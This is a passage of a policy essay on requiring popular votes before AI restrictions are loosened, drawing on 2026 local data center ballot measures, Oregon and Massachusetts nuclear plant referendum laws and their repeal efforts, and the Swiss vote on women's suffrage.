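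Some electorates have approved proposals they had earlier rejected. In Fisher and Renwick's data, Danish support for the European Union's Maastricht Treaty rose from 49.3% in 1992 to 56.8% in 1993, after Denmark had won exemptions from parts of it. Support for legal abortion in Portugal rose from 49.1% in 1998 to 59.3% in 2007. Both proposals had nearly won the first time, and someone with the power to call another vote chose to do so. A proposal that lost by 17 to 63 would need a much larger gain in support.

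The calculation also depends on someone calling a vote in each two-year period. If there is only a one-in-four chance of that, and a vote still succeeds 20% of the time, the chance of approval per period falls to 5%, and the chance within ten years falls from 67% to 23%. If nobody ever calls a vote, the chance is zero, even if most people would vote yes.

The agenda-setter model shows why a proposer might refuse to call a vote. Suppose the default strictness is 7 and only the government can call a vote. The median voter wants 6, but the government wants 7, so it calls no vote because any looser rule would leave it worse off. A government that wants looser rules may also wait, because a campaign is expensive and a defeat could embarrass it.

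Proposers tend to call votes they expect to win. Robinson told Grossmann that polls put support above 50% for about 90% of the ballot measures in his study. Change won most of the votes in 69% of national referendums, but that figure is therefore a poor guide to how the public would vote on a proposal that no government wanted to risk putting to a referendum.

A law could schedule votes at fixed intervals or let citizens call them by petition. Either would stop a government from blocking looser rules by doing nothing, but someone would still have to write the proposal. If opinion stayed as it was in June 2026, a scheduled vote to replace a ban with no regulation would probably fail every time, while a vote to replace it with safety standards could pass the first time.

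## How people voted on AI data centers in 2026

Local votes on data centers, the large buildings whose computers train and run AI models, are probably the closest thing so far to a real vote on AI restrictions. By early December 2026, voters in 13 states had decided 49 such measures, and the side favoring limits had won 46. Three of those wins created rules requiring voter approval for some future projects, which makes them small-scale versions of a popular mandate requirement.

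### The votes of November 3

Most of the voting took place on November 3, the day of the midterm elections, when voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures. Bonatesta (2026) sorted the results by type in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | All passed |
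| Partial ban, for example on large data centers only | 12 | All passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | All passed |
| Zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Both passed |
| Voter approval for certain large developments | 2 | Both passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Passed |
| Advisory question opposing data centers | 2 | Both passed |
| Advisory question supporting data centers | 7 | All failed |
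| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | All failed |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Failed |
| Extra review of large projects | 1 | Failed |

Only the last result, from Harwood, North Dakota, went against the side favoring limits. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker run by the polling firm Redbud Consulting, used a slightly different list. It covered 45 measures and had the same single exception, according to Rogelberg's *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (2026).

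Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, put the overall vote against data center development at 77%. Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*, reported similar results in Illinois. Nearly 80% of voters in Joliet said the city council should not approve AI data centers, 77.5% in Bloomington wanted a moratorium on the largest ones, and between 74% and 83% in four townships near St. Louis opposed future data centers. All of these Illinois votes were advisory, so officials can ignore them.

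Voters almost always chose the side less favorable to data centers, whether that meant voting yes or no. In *Data Centers on the Ballot*, Montminy (2026), who works for a lobbying firm, counted 28 measures in which a yes vote meant limits and 13 in which it meant allowing or supporting data centers. Voters approved 27 of the 28 and rejected all 13. Their approval of new limits may still be consistent with the evidence that voters favor the status quo, because a new ban changes the law but leaves the land as it is. Someone who dislikes change could vote for a ban and against a rezoning for the same reason.

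### Harwood, North Dakota

Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, a city of fewer than 1,000 people, voted 325 to 105 against a proposed review process for large projects (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Before approving a large project, the city would have had to get an independent review of the technical information, publish more of that information, hold a public hearing and explain its decision in writing with substantial evidence.

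The measure came too late to affect the data center that prompted it. The city council rezoned 320 acres for the developer Applied Digital in September 2025, and residents told Rogelberg they learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began. The mayor had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company in July.

The mayor opposed the measure because it also covered other kinds of business and, he said, would cost too much for so small a city. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reported that the regional chamber of commerce and a group of residents paid for mailers against it. Michael Swartz, who campaigned for the measure, complained that someone had rewritten the ballot summary to make the review sound more burdensome. He said he would probably have voted no if he had read only the summary. Wording alone is unlikely to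 explain the defeat, because the largest effect Barber and colleagues found in their ballot experiments was 8 points, which would have raised support from 24% to only 32%.

Harwood's residents were voting on a procedure, though headlines described the town as having voted for data centers. Some of the 325 may dislike data centers but have thought the review was too expensive, or useless now that one was already being built. The result suggests that a mild measure isn't always easier to pass than a ban. Voters can see what a ban would do, while a review costs money and may still end in approval.

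### Votes earlier and later in the year

Voters decided six measures before November, and data centers lost in all of them. The widest known margins were in Monterey Park, California, where 86% voted for a ban (*June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026), and Wrightstown, Wisconsin, where 87% opposed data centers in an August advisory vote. The Monterey Park ban is permanent and the first in California, according to *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026). It stopped at least one project that was almost ready for construction. The other votes were in Port Washington, Wisconsin; Augusta Township, Michigan; and two New Hampshire towns, Canterbury and Nottingham.

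The first clear win for a data center project came on December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas. Platt (2026) reported in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* that voters there approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction. The city council had authorized the bonds in July, and residents then collected 425 signatures on each of two petitions to force a vote. McCauley (2026) pointed out in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that a no vote would not in itself have stopped construction, because the ballot covered the financing and the company's payments in place of ordinary taxes.

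Both places where the side favoring limits lost already had a data center in development. In Clarksville, opposition began only after the developers started clearing trees, according to *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (Platt, 2026). By the time of the vote, much of the disruption had happened and the remaining choice was largely about money. People may be more willing to accept a data center once it is there, but the pattern isn't reliable, because Port Washington residents voted for tighter control when a huge data center campus was already in development there.

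Two more votes are due in December. On December 8, Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium. A week later, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a ban on data centers that use 25 megawatts or more. Many of this year's bans use that threshold, which exempts smaller data centers.

### Local rules that require a popular vote

In 2026, three cities adopted rules that give residents a vote on certain future developments. The wording comes from Bonatesta and from Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

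| City | What now needs voters' approval | Share voting for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin (April) | A tax incremental district with a projected base value of $10 million or more, or project costs above $10 million | 66% |
| Janesville, Wisconsin (November) | Sale, lease, transfer or development of one former factory site for a project costing more than $450 million | 63% |
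| Grove City, Ohio (November) | Any development that takes up over 50 acres, needs over 20 megawatts of power or draws over 500,000 gallons of water daily | A majority |

None of the rules applies only to data centers. In a tax incremental district, a city pays for roads and other works that a development needs, and recovers the money from the extra property tax the development brings in. Port Washington's residents therefore gained control over a subsidy, and a developer that doesn't need the subsidy could build without their approval. Janesville's rule covers a single property, where General Motors once made cars, and the data center proposal that led to the petition had already collapsed. Grove City's rule is the broadest because it applies to the whole city and also sets standards for a project's effects on the community.

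The two Wisconsin rules passed with much smaller majorities than the 74% to 87% in the Illinois, Monterey Park and Wrightstown votes. These results and the defeat in Harwood suggest that people are more willing to vote against a data center than for a new procedure, although the comparison covers only a few towns. The Janesville rule also faced an organized campaign with billboards, and business groups argued that the rule would make it harder to redevelop a site that needs $30 million of environmental cleanup.

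By early December, no project appeared to have gone to a vote under any of the three rules, two of which were only a month old. It is therefore too early to say whether residents will use the rules to approve projects on better terms or to reject them all.

There might never be many of these referendums. *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026) reports that the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce warned after the Janesville result that the uncertainty of a referendum can send investment elsewhere. The argument is plausible because almost every other American city lets a developer build without a referendum, though the association had reason to exaggerate. It opposes such rules and had joined other business groups in suing Port Washington to block its measure. If developers stay away, the rule will block large projects without a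 vote. This effect would be hard to detect in Janesville, where the association says the site has already been empty for two decades.

Votes on particular projects give some idea of how residents might use an approval rule. Five places held them in 2026:

| Place | What voters decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Augusta Township, Michigan | Rezoning of farmland and residential land | Rejected |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Four rezonings, for a proposed $6 billion data center | All rejected |
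| Boulder City, Nevada | Data centers as an allowed use of certain land | Rejected |
| Ashville, Ohio | Terms for negotiations with the developer EdgeConneX | Rejected |
| Clarksville, Arkansas | Two bond issues | Both approved |

Under an approval rule, projects in four of the five places would have failed. But in most of these cases, residents had petitioned for a vote because they objected to the project. A rule that sent every large project to the ballot would also cover projects that nobody minds, and voters would presumably approve more of those.

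A proposal in Massachusetts goes much further. According to Montminy, an initiative filed in August would require a data center to win approval from two-thirds of local voters and obtain certificates about its electricity and water supply before it could get a permit. If its backers collect enough signatures, it could go to a statewide vote in November 2028. Neither Wisconsin city's approval rule received two-thirds of the vote.

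### The gap between the polls and the votes

In September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). Even in June 2026, more people in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred a local data center with AI safeguards than preferred no data center. Voters appeared much more opposed to data centers, but most of the difference disappears when the votes are compared with polls that didn't mention safeguards. The table leaves out people who were neutral or unsure.

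| Poll or vote in 2026 | Against data centers |
|---|---|
| Politico and Public First, July: a data center within 3 miles of home | 63% |
| Annenberg, February–March: new data centers in the area | 70% |
| AI Policy Institute, June: no data centers, or data centers without AI rules | 73% |
| AI Policy Institute, June: no data centers, or data centers with AI safeguards | 45% |
| Local votes, November 3 (Mahoney) | 77% |

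The local vote results are within 4 points of the poll result for the question that offered a choice between a ban and a data center without AI rules. Most local voters had roughly that choice. A town can ban or permit a building, but it has little power to make an AI company test its models or help workers who lose their jobs elsewhere, so a local ballot could hardly have offered the safeguards described in the survey. The close match is partly luck, since the survey was national and the votes took place in a few dozen communities.

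Towns can demand local safeguards, such as protection from higher electricity bills, but the evidence is mixed on whether these win people over. Voters in Perry, Ohio, passed the measure on financial guarantees, which makes data center developers share the risk rather than keeping them out. DeForest, Wisconsin, turned down a $12 billion project whose developer had promised more community investment and protection than any before it, according to *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026). DeForest's decision was not a ballot measure, so its residents might have voted differently.

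Some residents may also doubt that developers will keep their promises. Three days after Joliet's vote, Miller linked to a report that the developers of a data center there were refusing to pay $587 million in advance to keep the project's costs off other customers' electricity bills. Since the elections, AI companies including OpenAI have been promoting data centers by promising community benefits, Rogelberg reported.

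Opponents also chose where many of the votes took place and what was on the ballot. Of the 38 measures Ballotpedia had counted by September, 31 reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, and Ohio accounted for 21 of the 41 votes in November. Suppose half of all towns oppose data centers by 60% to 40% and the other half accept them by the same margin. If petitions succeed only in the first half, data centers will lose every vote even though the country is evenly divided. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, so the city held no vote and is missing from the results.

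But officials blocked or avoided some votes. A judge ruled that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not hold a referendum on tax breaks for a data center. In Mason, Michigan, opponents petitioned against a data center ordinance that they considered too weak, and the council repealed it instead of holding a vote. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting. Residents might well have won both votes. Voters also favored limits where officials themselves put the question on the ballot, as in Monterey Park and Boulder City.

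Turnout is a weaker explanation. Small electorates decided some of the measures, such as Port Washington's in April, when about 4,100 people voted. But 41 of the 49 votes took place on the day of the midterms, when people were also voting for Congress and state offices. Miller cites a national poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. This suggests AI mattered more to voters than earlier polls had indicated, although the question combined AI with data centers, so it is unclear which of the two they had in mind.

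Concerns about local effects probably mattered more than views about AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) named electricity costs, land use and local control as voters' main concerns. An organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers at almost every door he knocked on. Annenberg's finding that heavy users of AI oppose local data centers nearly as often as non-users also fits this explanation. Many people were angry about secrecy too. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for more openness about data centers, told Schulz that residents were tired of learning about projects long after officials did.

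### What local votes can show about AI oversight

The data center votes are good evidence that public unease about the AI industry can last through a campaign and lead to binding rules. Support for ballot measures usually falls before the vote, yet the side favoring limits did at least as well in November as in the national polls. This counts against the view that voters lose interest in restrictions once a decision has consequences.

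The 13 defeated measures that favored data centers most closely resemble a vote on loosening AI rules, because voters were deciding whether to allow or welcome something. But seven of the 13 had no legal force, and the other six came from only three communities. Clarksville voters then approved two such proposals.

A town also gives up little by refusing. If the developer builds in the next county, residents can still use the same chatbots and avoid the noise, though they lose the tax revenue and jobs. A country that refused to lift a ban on advanced AI would lose any medicines or economic growth AI might have brought, unless it could get these benefits from abroad. Voters might therefore be more willing to lift a national ban than to approve a local data center. But they would also have to consider risks that weren't relevant to a zoning vote, such as losing control of AI.

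None of the 49 measures set rules for how companies build or test AI models, and no state held a statewide vote even on data centers. Campaigners in Ohio tried to put a constitutional amendment against data centers above 25 megawatts on the ballot but missed the July deadline for collecting 413,487 signatures. According to Montminy, they now hope for a vote in November 2027.

Most of the bans are only weeks old, and no town has yet voted on whether to lift one. The three six-month moratoriums in Maine will expire in the spring of 2027 unless the towns extend them, but the permanent bans will stay in force until someone proposes a repeal and wins. Repeal may be difficult even where opposition softens, because local politicians have seen that the issue can threaten their jobs. Montminy also lists recall elections over data center decisions, in which voters can remove officials before their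 terms end.

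## What happened where nuclear plants need voters' approval

The local rules on data centers are too new to show whether voters would use them to approve anything. Oregon and Massachusetts have required a statewide vote on any new nuclear plant since the early 1980s, and neither state has held such a vote. But both laws also set a condition on nuclear waste that no company can meet by itself, so the halt in new plants is weak evidence of how people would have voted.

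### The two procedures

Oregonians adopted Measure 7 in 1980 by 53% to 47%, according to Willamette Week's *Ballot Initiative Would Pave Way for Rebirth of Nuclear Power in Oregon*. In November 1982, Massachusetts voters approved a ballot question that became Chapter 503 of that year's laws. The vote was 1,249,462 to 602,955, or 67% to 33%, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts 1982 ballot measures*. Both votes came soon after the 1979 partial meltdown at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island plant.

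In Oregon, a company that wants to build a nuclear plant needs a site certificate from the state's Energy Facility Siting Council. Before issuing one, the council must find that the federal government has licensed a repository for the permanent disposal of the plant's high-level radioactive waste. If the council then proposes to issue the certificate, the proposal goes to voters at the next available statewide general election, under Oregon Public Law's *ORS 469.597*.

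In Massachusetts, the legislature has to act first. The official ballot summary, preserved in the City of Somerville's *1982 Nov 2 :: State of Massachusetts :: Question 3 :: Initiative Petition*, lists five findings that it must make before a plant can go to the voters:

1. The plant is the best means of meeting energy needs, on economic, safety, environmental and social grounds.
2. A federally licensed facility exists for disposing of its high-level waste.
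3. The plant has an approved emergency plan.
4. Standards for radioactive pollution are in place.
5. A demonstrated, federally approved technology exists for decommissioning the plant.

A majority of voters must then approve the plant at a statewide election.

Like the *Statement on Superintelligence*, both laws pair a condition for experts or officials with a condition for the public.

| | Oregon | Massachusetts | *Statement on Superintelligence* |
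|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Each new plant | Each new plant | Superintelligence in general |
| Expert or official condition | A licensed waste repository | Five findings on need, waste and safety | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control |
| Who decides whether it is met | The siting council | The legislature | Not specified |
| Public condition | A statewide vote | A majority in a statewide vote | Strong public buy-in |

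The nuclear laws specify who decides more exactly than the Statement does. They also require a separate vote on each plant, so a state could approve a single reactor and see how it performed before approving a second. The Statement's prohibition covers a whole technology, and its signers did not propose lifting it piece by piece.

The first finding Massachusetts requires from legislators, that a nuclear plant is the best way to meet the state's energy needs, is hardly technical. A legislator who dislikes nuclear power for any reason can deny it. If an AI law required legislators to find that superintelligence was the best way to cure diseases, they could block superintelligence before the public voted on it.

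### Why no plant has reached the ballot

No nuclear plant could have gone to the voters under either law, because the waste condition must be met first and the United States still has no licensed repository for high-level waste. This order was deliberate. The Oregon Attorney General (1981) called the repository condition the "principal thrust" of Measure 7, with the vote to follow only if the council found that a repository existed.

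The unmet waste condition, rather than the voters, is blocking new plants indefinitely in both states. If the delay caused by public consent is counted only from when that condition is met, the voting requirement has not yet added any delay in either state. An AI law that required scientific agreement and then a popular vote before it could be loosened might stay in force for decades because scientists never agreed, and nobody would learn what voters thought.

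The closest evidence comes from votes on plants that were already running. In 1992 Oregonians rejected ballot measures that would have shut Trojan, the state's only commercial nuclear plant. In 1982, 56% of Maine's voters opposed ending the use of nuclear power within five years (Ballotpedia's *Maine Nuclear Fission for Electricity Prohibition, Nuclear Power Question (1982)*). The next year, Maine's legislature barred construction of any nuclear plant without voters' approval (Maine Legislature's *1983 PL c540* (1983)).

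Oregonians had therefore restricted new plants but kept the one they had. This fits voters' general preference for the status quo in ballot measures, and it suggests that they might accept the AI models they already use while refusing more powerful ones. It also shows that a majority in these states did not insist on ending nuclear power regardless of the consequences. But keeping a working plant is much easier than agreeing to a new one, so these votes can't show whether voters would have approved a new plant.

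### How a required vote discourages proposals

The Plymouth Independent (2026) reported that people who want to repeal Chapter 503 say the law works as a ban because it discourages companies from considering Massachusetts. The business association that objected to Janesville's rule made the same complaint.

Oregon's procedure shows why a company might not propose a plant there even if the repository existed. The vote comes after the company has chosen a site, designed the plant and taken its application through the council. General elections take place every two years, so the company might then wait a long time for the vote. It may also start without knowing the rules, because under Oregon Public Law's *OAR 345-076-0012*, the council may adopt siting standards for nuclear plants once somebody gives notice of intent to apply.

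Suppose an application costs $100 million, and an approved plant would bring the company $400 million after construction costs. If the chance of a yes vote is p, the expected gain in millions of dollars is

400p − 100

At a 60% chance of approval, the company expects to gain $140 million and applies. At 25% it expects to gain nothing, and below that it does not apply, so a proposal with a 20% chance of approval would never reach voters.

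The effect is stronger if the company can build elsewhere without a vote. In a neighboring state with the same costs and profits, it would gain 400 − 100, or $300 million. With a 90% chance of approval, the Oregon project is worth $260 million, so the company would choose the neighboring state. A state could therefore lose every project even if its voters would almost certainly have approved them. The same calculation would apply to a national rule on AI for any company free to move its work to another country.

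Something like this may have happened on the Columbia River. In 2024 Amazon announced an investment in small modular reactors in southeastern Washington to power its data centers on the Oregon side. KLCC's *Nuclear energy push stalls out, but opponents sense a ‘shift’ in Oregon* (2025) called the arrangement a workaround to Oregon's ban. But Washington already has a working nuclear plant in that area, which may have attracted Amazon regardless of the ban. Even without the voting requirement, the repository condition would have kept the reactors out of Oregon.

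Holtec owns the closed Pilgrim plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts, which still has its high-voltage lines. The company's spokesman, Patrick O'Brien, told the Plymouth Independent that the site would be at the top of the list for a new plant in the state. Yet Holtec wants to build small reactors in Michigan, Tennessee, New Jersey and Utah. O'Brien said that Massachusetts would still be behind more welcoming states if it repealed the 1982 law, because a company needs confidence that political support will last through several administrations before it can finance a multibillion-dollar project.

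State Senator Julian Cyr, who helped lead the effort to keep the vote, agreed that repeal alone would probably not attract a builder, because the state has other health and safety rules. If O'Brien and Cyr are right, the required vote is one of several reasons companies stay away, and removing it might change little at first.

### Costs, waste and weak demand

The long halt in nuclear construction that Heninger blamed on federal rules also affected states that did not require a vote. Oregon and Massachusetts might therefore have built no nuclear plants even without their laws.

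Both states' existing plants also closed. Trojan closed in 1993, the year after voters voted against closing it, and Pilgrim closed in 2019. The voting requirements covered only new plants, so they can't explain either closure.

The United States has no permanent repository for nuclear waste, but this did not stop construction everywhere. American plants store their used fuel on site, and the reactor completed in 2023 was able to open. The lack of a repository bars construction outright only in states whose laws require one. Campaigners for a safety condition on AI may face a similar choice between a condition that companies can meet with interim measures and one that requires solving a problem nobody has yet solved.

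Weak demand is another likely cause. Americans' use of electricity barely grew between the mid-2000s and the early 2020s, so there was little reason to build large plants of any kind. Data centers have since increased demand. Garcia (2026) writes in *Massachusetts Needs to Stop Debating and Address the Energy Affordability Crisis Now* that the queue of data center projects in Massachusetts has grown almost exponentially in two years and that the cost of electricity there has risen by more than 40% in five years.

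The serious attempts at repeal came when demand and prices rose. For most of their history, the nuclear laws blocked plants that few companies were trying to build, so the laws were easy to keep. A ban on superintelligence would block something companies already wanted to build, so pressure to lift the ban would probably start immediately. The 40-year survival of the nuclear laws is therefore a poor guide to how long an AI restriction would last.

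### Attempts to repeal Oregon's law

Measure 7 is an ordinary statute, so Oregon's legislature can repeal it. Kelly Campbell of the environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper, who has followed nuclear bills in the state for 15 years, told KLCC that she usually sees one or two a year. She was tracking 13 in 2025.

The sponsors have disagreed about whether repeal should need voters' approval. In 2023, the summary of one bill to remove both requirements, the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 831*, included no referendum, while another bill would have gone to the voters. Sponsors were split again in 2025. Senate Bill 215 would have repealed the repository condition and the voting requirement, but only if voters agreed at the next general election (Reiley, 2025, *SB 215 -1, -3 Staff Measure Summary*). One proposed amendment would have narrowed the bill to an exemption for small modular reactors,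 and another would have replaced it with an official study of the rules that such reactors would need.

House Bill 2410, one of the 2025 bills that got furthest, would have allowed a pilot project with small reactors in Umatilla County if local voters approved. A House committee recommended it, but it stalled in the committee that handles spending. In June its chief sponsor, Representative Bobby Levy, said it was unlikely to advance because legislators had to make hard choices about money. The Confederated Tribes of the Umatilla Indian Reservation opposed the bill because they feared pollution could harm hunting, fishing and other rights under their treaty with the United States. Levy planned to bring back nuclear legislation in 2026 or 2027.

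The bill still required public consent but moved the vote from the state to the county. That would leave the decision to the people who would get most of the jobs and live closest to the danger, while people elsewhere in Oregon, who could also suffer from an accident, would lose their vote. An AI pilot could not divide the public as neatly by location, because a dangerous model might do harm far from the community that agreed to host it.

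Citizens can also bypass the legislature. Initiative Petition 18, filed by Ian Loney of Neskowin, would repeal both of Measure 7's requirements. Loney argues that existing federal and state laws already provide enough oversight. He needed 1,000 sponsorship signatures before he could start collecting the much larger number required to reach the ballot. Willamette Week expected any vote to take place in November 2028.

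Measure 7 prescribes votes on particular plants. In a vote on the petition, Oregonians would instead decide whether to give up their power over all future plants, without knowing where a plant would be, who would run it or what it would cost. Someone who likes nuclear power could still vote no to keep a say. A proposal to abolish a mandate requirement for AI could lose for the same reason, even if most voters would have approved a particular system.

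### The fight over repeal in Massachusetts

Governor Maura Healey proposed repealing Chapter 503 in May 2025, as part of a large bill to lower energy costs. According to WBUR's *Healey eyes nuclear, rolling back fees to try and lower energy costs*, her officials argued that nuclear power was the only source of electricity in the state that needed a statewide vote. They also cited a study by the regional grid operator, which estimated that small modular reactors could help New England meet its 2050 climate targets with 57% less construction and 33% lower capital costs than a plan without new nuclear power.

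| Date | What happened to the proposal |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Healey includes repeal in her energy bill |
| February 26, 2026 | The House passes its version, with repeal, by 128 to 27 |
| July 1, 2026 | The Senate passes its version, without repeal, by 32 to 8 |
| July 2026 | A joint committee starts to negotiate a single bill |
| January 5, 2027 | The legislative session ends |

Neither vote is a good measure of what legislators think about the referendum. The repeal was a single line in a House bill of more than 100 pages, according to *Repeal of 1982 nuclear law gaining traction on Beacon Hill* (Barnes, 2026). Representative Hadley Luddy co-sponsored an amendment to remove that line, but still voted for the bill after the amendment failed. Some of the 32 senators who passed the Senate version may likewise have cared mostly about electricity prices.

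The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3166* (2026) adds nuclear fission to the definition of clean energy in a state law. Senators were apparently willing to encourage nuclear power while leaving the final decision on each plant to the public.

The joint committee's bill will be a package that each chamber can only accept or reject, much like the proposals in the agenda-setter model. The governor cannot veto individual parts either, because it is not a spending bill, according to MAPC's *Senate Energy Affordability Bill Summary* (2026). Legislators could therefore end the public's right to vote on nuclear plants because they wanted cheaper electricity, or keep that right because they could not agree on energy efficiency programs.

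The talks had produced no agreement by early December 2026. On November 24, Wolman (2026) reported in *‘We’re at a sensitive moment’* that leading negotiators were warning the talks could collapse. Healy (2026) reported in *Power moves and penny pinches* that lawmakers were still considering repeal on November 30, and Garcia described the talks as a stalemate on December 3. If the session ends without a bill, Chapter 503 stays in force and supporters of repeal will have to start again.

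### Whether legislators should undo a popular vote

Opponents of repeal object to the method as much as to the reactors. Diane Turco, who directs the campaign group Cape Downwinders, told Barnes that the law protects the public and that the government should follow it rather than repeal it. Luddy was also concerned that repeal would take away the public's ability to weigh in. In its *Massachusetts Call to Action*, the Clamshell Alliance accused the governor of slipping the repeal into an obscure passage of a massive bill.

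Healey answered that elected officials have a responsibility to discuss nuclear power with residents and address their concerns. She acknowledged that people have real worries about accidents and the storage of used fuel (Athol Daily News, *Nuclear debate heats up on Beacon Hill*, 2026), but said the technology had evolved since Three Mile Island.

The age of the original vote weakens the opponents' case. Nobody under 62 was old enough to vote on Chapter 503 in 1982. Peter Bergel, who directed Oregon's Measure 7 campaign, wrote in *No Nukes Then; No Nukes Now* (Bergel, 2025) that many current voters had not been born in 1980, and concluded that campaigners needed to educate the public again. A supporter of repeal could instead conclude that a decision from 1980 should not bind people who had no part in it.

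However, besides preserving an old decision, Chapter 503 gives today's voters a say on any new plant, and repeal would take that away without asking them. This is the better version of the opponents' argument, and Oregon's Senate Bill 215 would have addressed it by putting repeal to a referendum.

A coalition of campaign groups defended Chapter 503 in a letter published by the Daily Hampshire Gazette (*Nuclear Letter*, 2026), writing that the law "is not a moratorium" but a set of reasonable guardrails. Bergel likewise blamed the nuclear industry for failing to meet Measure 7's conditions. Either state could indeed approve a plant if the conditions were met. But the industry can't license a repository, and after more than 40 years without one, the effect has been the same as a moratorium. A similar rule for AI could have the same result even if its writers meant it to be temporary.

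The dispute also exposes a weakness in any mandate requirement that is only a statute, because the legislature can repeal it. Putting the requirement in a constitution would protect it better but would also make any mistake in it harder to correct. In Oregon and Massachusetts, legislators' reluctance to overrule voters may have given the statutes some of the same protection.

### Repeal in other states

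Many states restricted nuclear construction without requiring a referendum, and several have since repealed or eased those restrictions. Athol Daily News, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported that Montana, West Virginia and Illinois had repealed theirs since 2021 and that 11 states still had them. New Jersey then ended its nearly 50-year-old moratorium. Shemkus, in *New Jersey repeals nuclear ban*, reported that Governor Mikie Sherrill called the law outdated and said it no longer made sense. Massachusetts officials, counting more broadly, say 8 of 14 states with a moratorium or similar rule have eased it since 2020.

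Unlike the others in this group, Montana's law did require a public vote. Montanans adopted it by initiative in 1978, and the legislature repealed it in 2021 without a public vote on the repeal. A legislature can therefore repeal a voting requirement that voters adopted, and Healey hopes to end the one in Massachusetts the same way.

If Maine's 1983 law is among the 11 restrictions, four of the 14 states required a vote, and one of them has repealed the requirement. Three of the other ten states, including New Jersey, have repealed their restrictions. With so few states, the difference between one in four and three in ten is not meaningful, but the similar rates give some reason to doubt that voting requirements are much harder to repeal than other restrictions. Legislators in both groups of states kept their laws for decades and began to reconsider them at about the same time.

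### National support for nuclear power

National opinion also changed in those years. Pew Research Center polls found that the share of Americans who favored more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. Gallup, which asks about nuclear energy as a source of electricity, found 62% in favor in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025.

Public support for a feared technology can therefore recover quickly. Support for nuclear power regained 17 points in nine years in Gallup's polls and rose 16 points in five years in Pew's. The gains did not follow a referendum or a new repository. Rising electricity prices, concern about the climate and the promise of smaller reactors may have contributed, though the polls can't separate their effects. If opinion on AI moved as far, a large majority for restrictions could become a minority within a decade.

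Going by Gallup's national figures, a proposal might have passed in 2010, failed in 2016 and passed in 2025, so the timing of a vote would have mattered a great deal. Support for California's ballot measures fell by an average of 11 points between the first poll and the vote. A fall of that size would reduce the recent majorities for nuclear power from 61% to 50% in Gallup's poll and from 59% to 48% in Pew's. Voters in Oregon and Massachusetts may also differ from the national average, and people who favor nuclear power in general may oppose a plant in their own state.

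Despite this change in opinion, neither state's law allows a vote on a new plant until the repository exists. A majority that wants one would first have to persuade the legislature to change the law or, in Oregon, collect enough signatures to change it themselves.

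## Required votes in other fields: delay, approval and repeal

Nuclear plants and data centers may be unusually unpopular, and the nuclear laws of Oregon and Massachusetts have never led to a vote on a new plant. Laws in other fields also require popular approval, and several have produced many votes. Swiss men had to approve women's right to vote, Coloradans have to approve higher taxes, and Australians have to approve every change to their national constitution. Voters in all three places often voted no, but they also approved some proposals much like ones they had rejected.

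### Votes for women in Switzerland

A change to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of voters nationwide and majorities in most of the cantons, or states, according to Le News' *Swiss women granted right to vote 50 years ago* (2021). Only men could vote in federal referendums before 1971, so women could get the vote only if male voters approved it.

The question of women's suffrage took decades to reach Switzerland's male voters. The Swiss Parliament's history of the campaign describes two motions for women's suffrage in 1918, which the government did not act on. A petition with 249,237 signatures also had no effect in 1929. In 1951, after several cantons had rejected women's suffrage, a government report concluded that a federal vote would be premature. The government changed its mind in 1957 because it wanted to require women to do civil protection service, and women's groups objected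 to new duties without the vote.

In February 1959, Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by 654,939 votes to 323,727 (67% against). They approved it on February 7, 1971, with 65.7% in favor (Library of Congress' *50 Years of Women's Suffrage in Switzerland* (2021)). Most of the delay came before the first vote, which was held 41 years after the 1918 motions and 12 years before approval. An earlier vote would probably have failed too.

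By 1971, many men could see that women's suffrage did no harm, because several cantons had already adopted it. Geneva, Neuchâtel and Vaud, the only cantons where most men had voted yes in 1959, let women vote in cantonal and local elections soon afterward. Basel-Stadt, Basel-Land, Ticino, Valais and Zurich followed between 1966 and 1970, according to IamExpat's *Over 100 years of struggle*. The government also considered signing the European Convention on Human Rights in 1968 without accepting its clause on women's political rights. After women's associations protested, it agreed to hold another referendum.

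The local trials can't account for the whole 33-point swing, because the cantons that went first were probably the ones where opinion was already changing fastest, and women in neighboring France and Italy had been voting since the 1940s. But the swing shows how far an electorate can move in 12 years. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, only 21% of those with a view preferred no regulation to a temporary ban on more powerful AI. A swing as large as the Swiss one would turn that into a narrow majority.

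Voters in the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden never agreed to let women vote in cantonal matters. The canton admitted them in 1990 only because the Federal Supreme Court ordered it to, according to nadja.co's *On this day in 1971, women in Switzerland gained the right to* (2024).

### Taxes in Colorado

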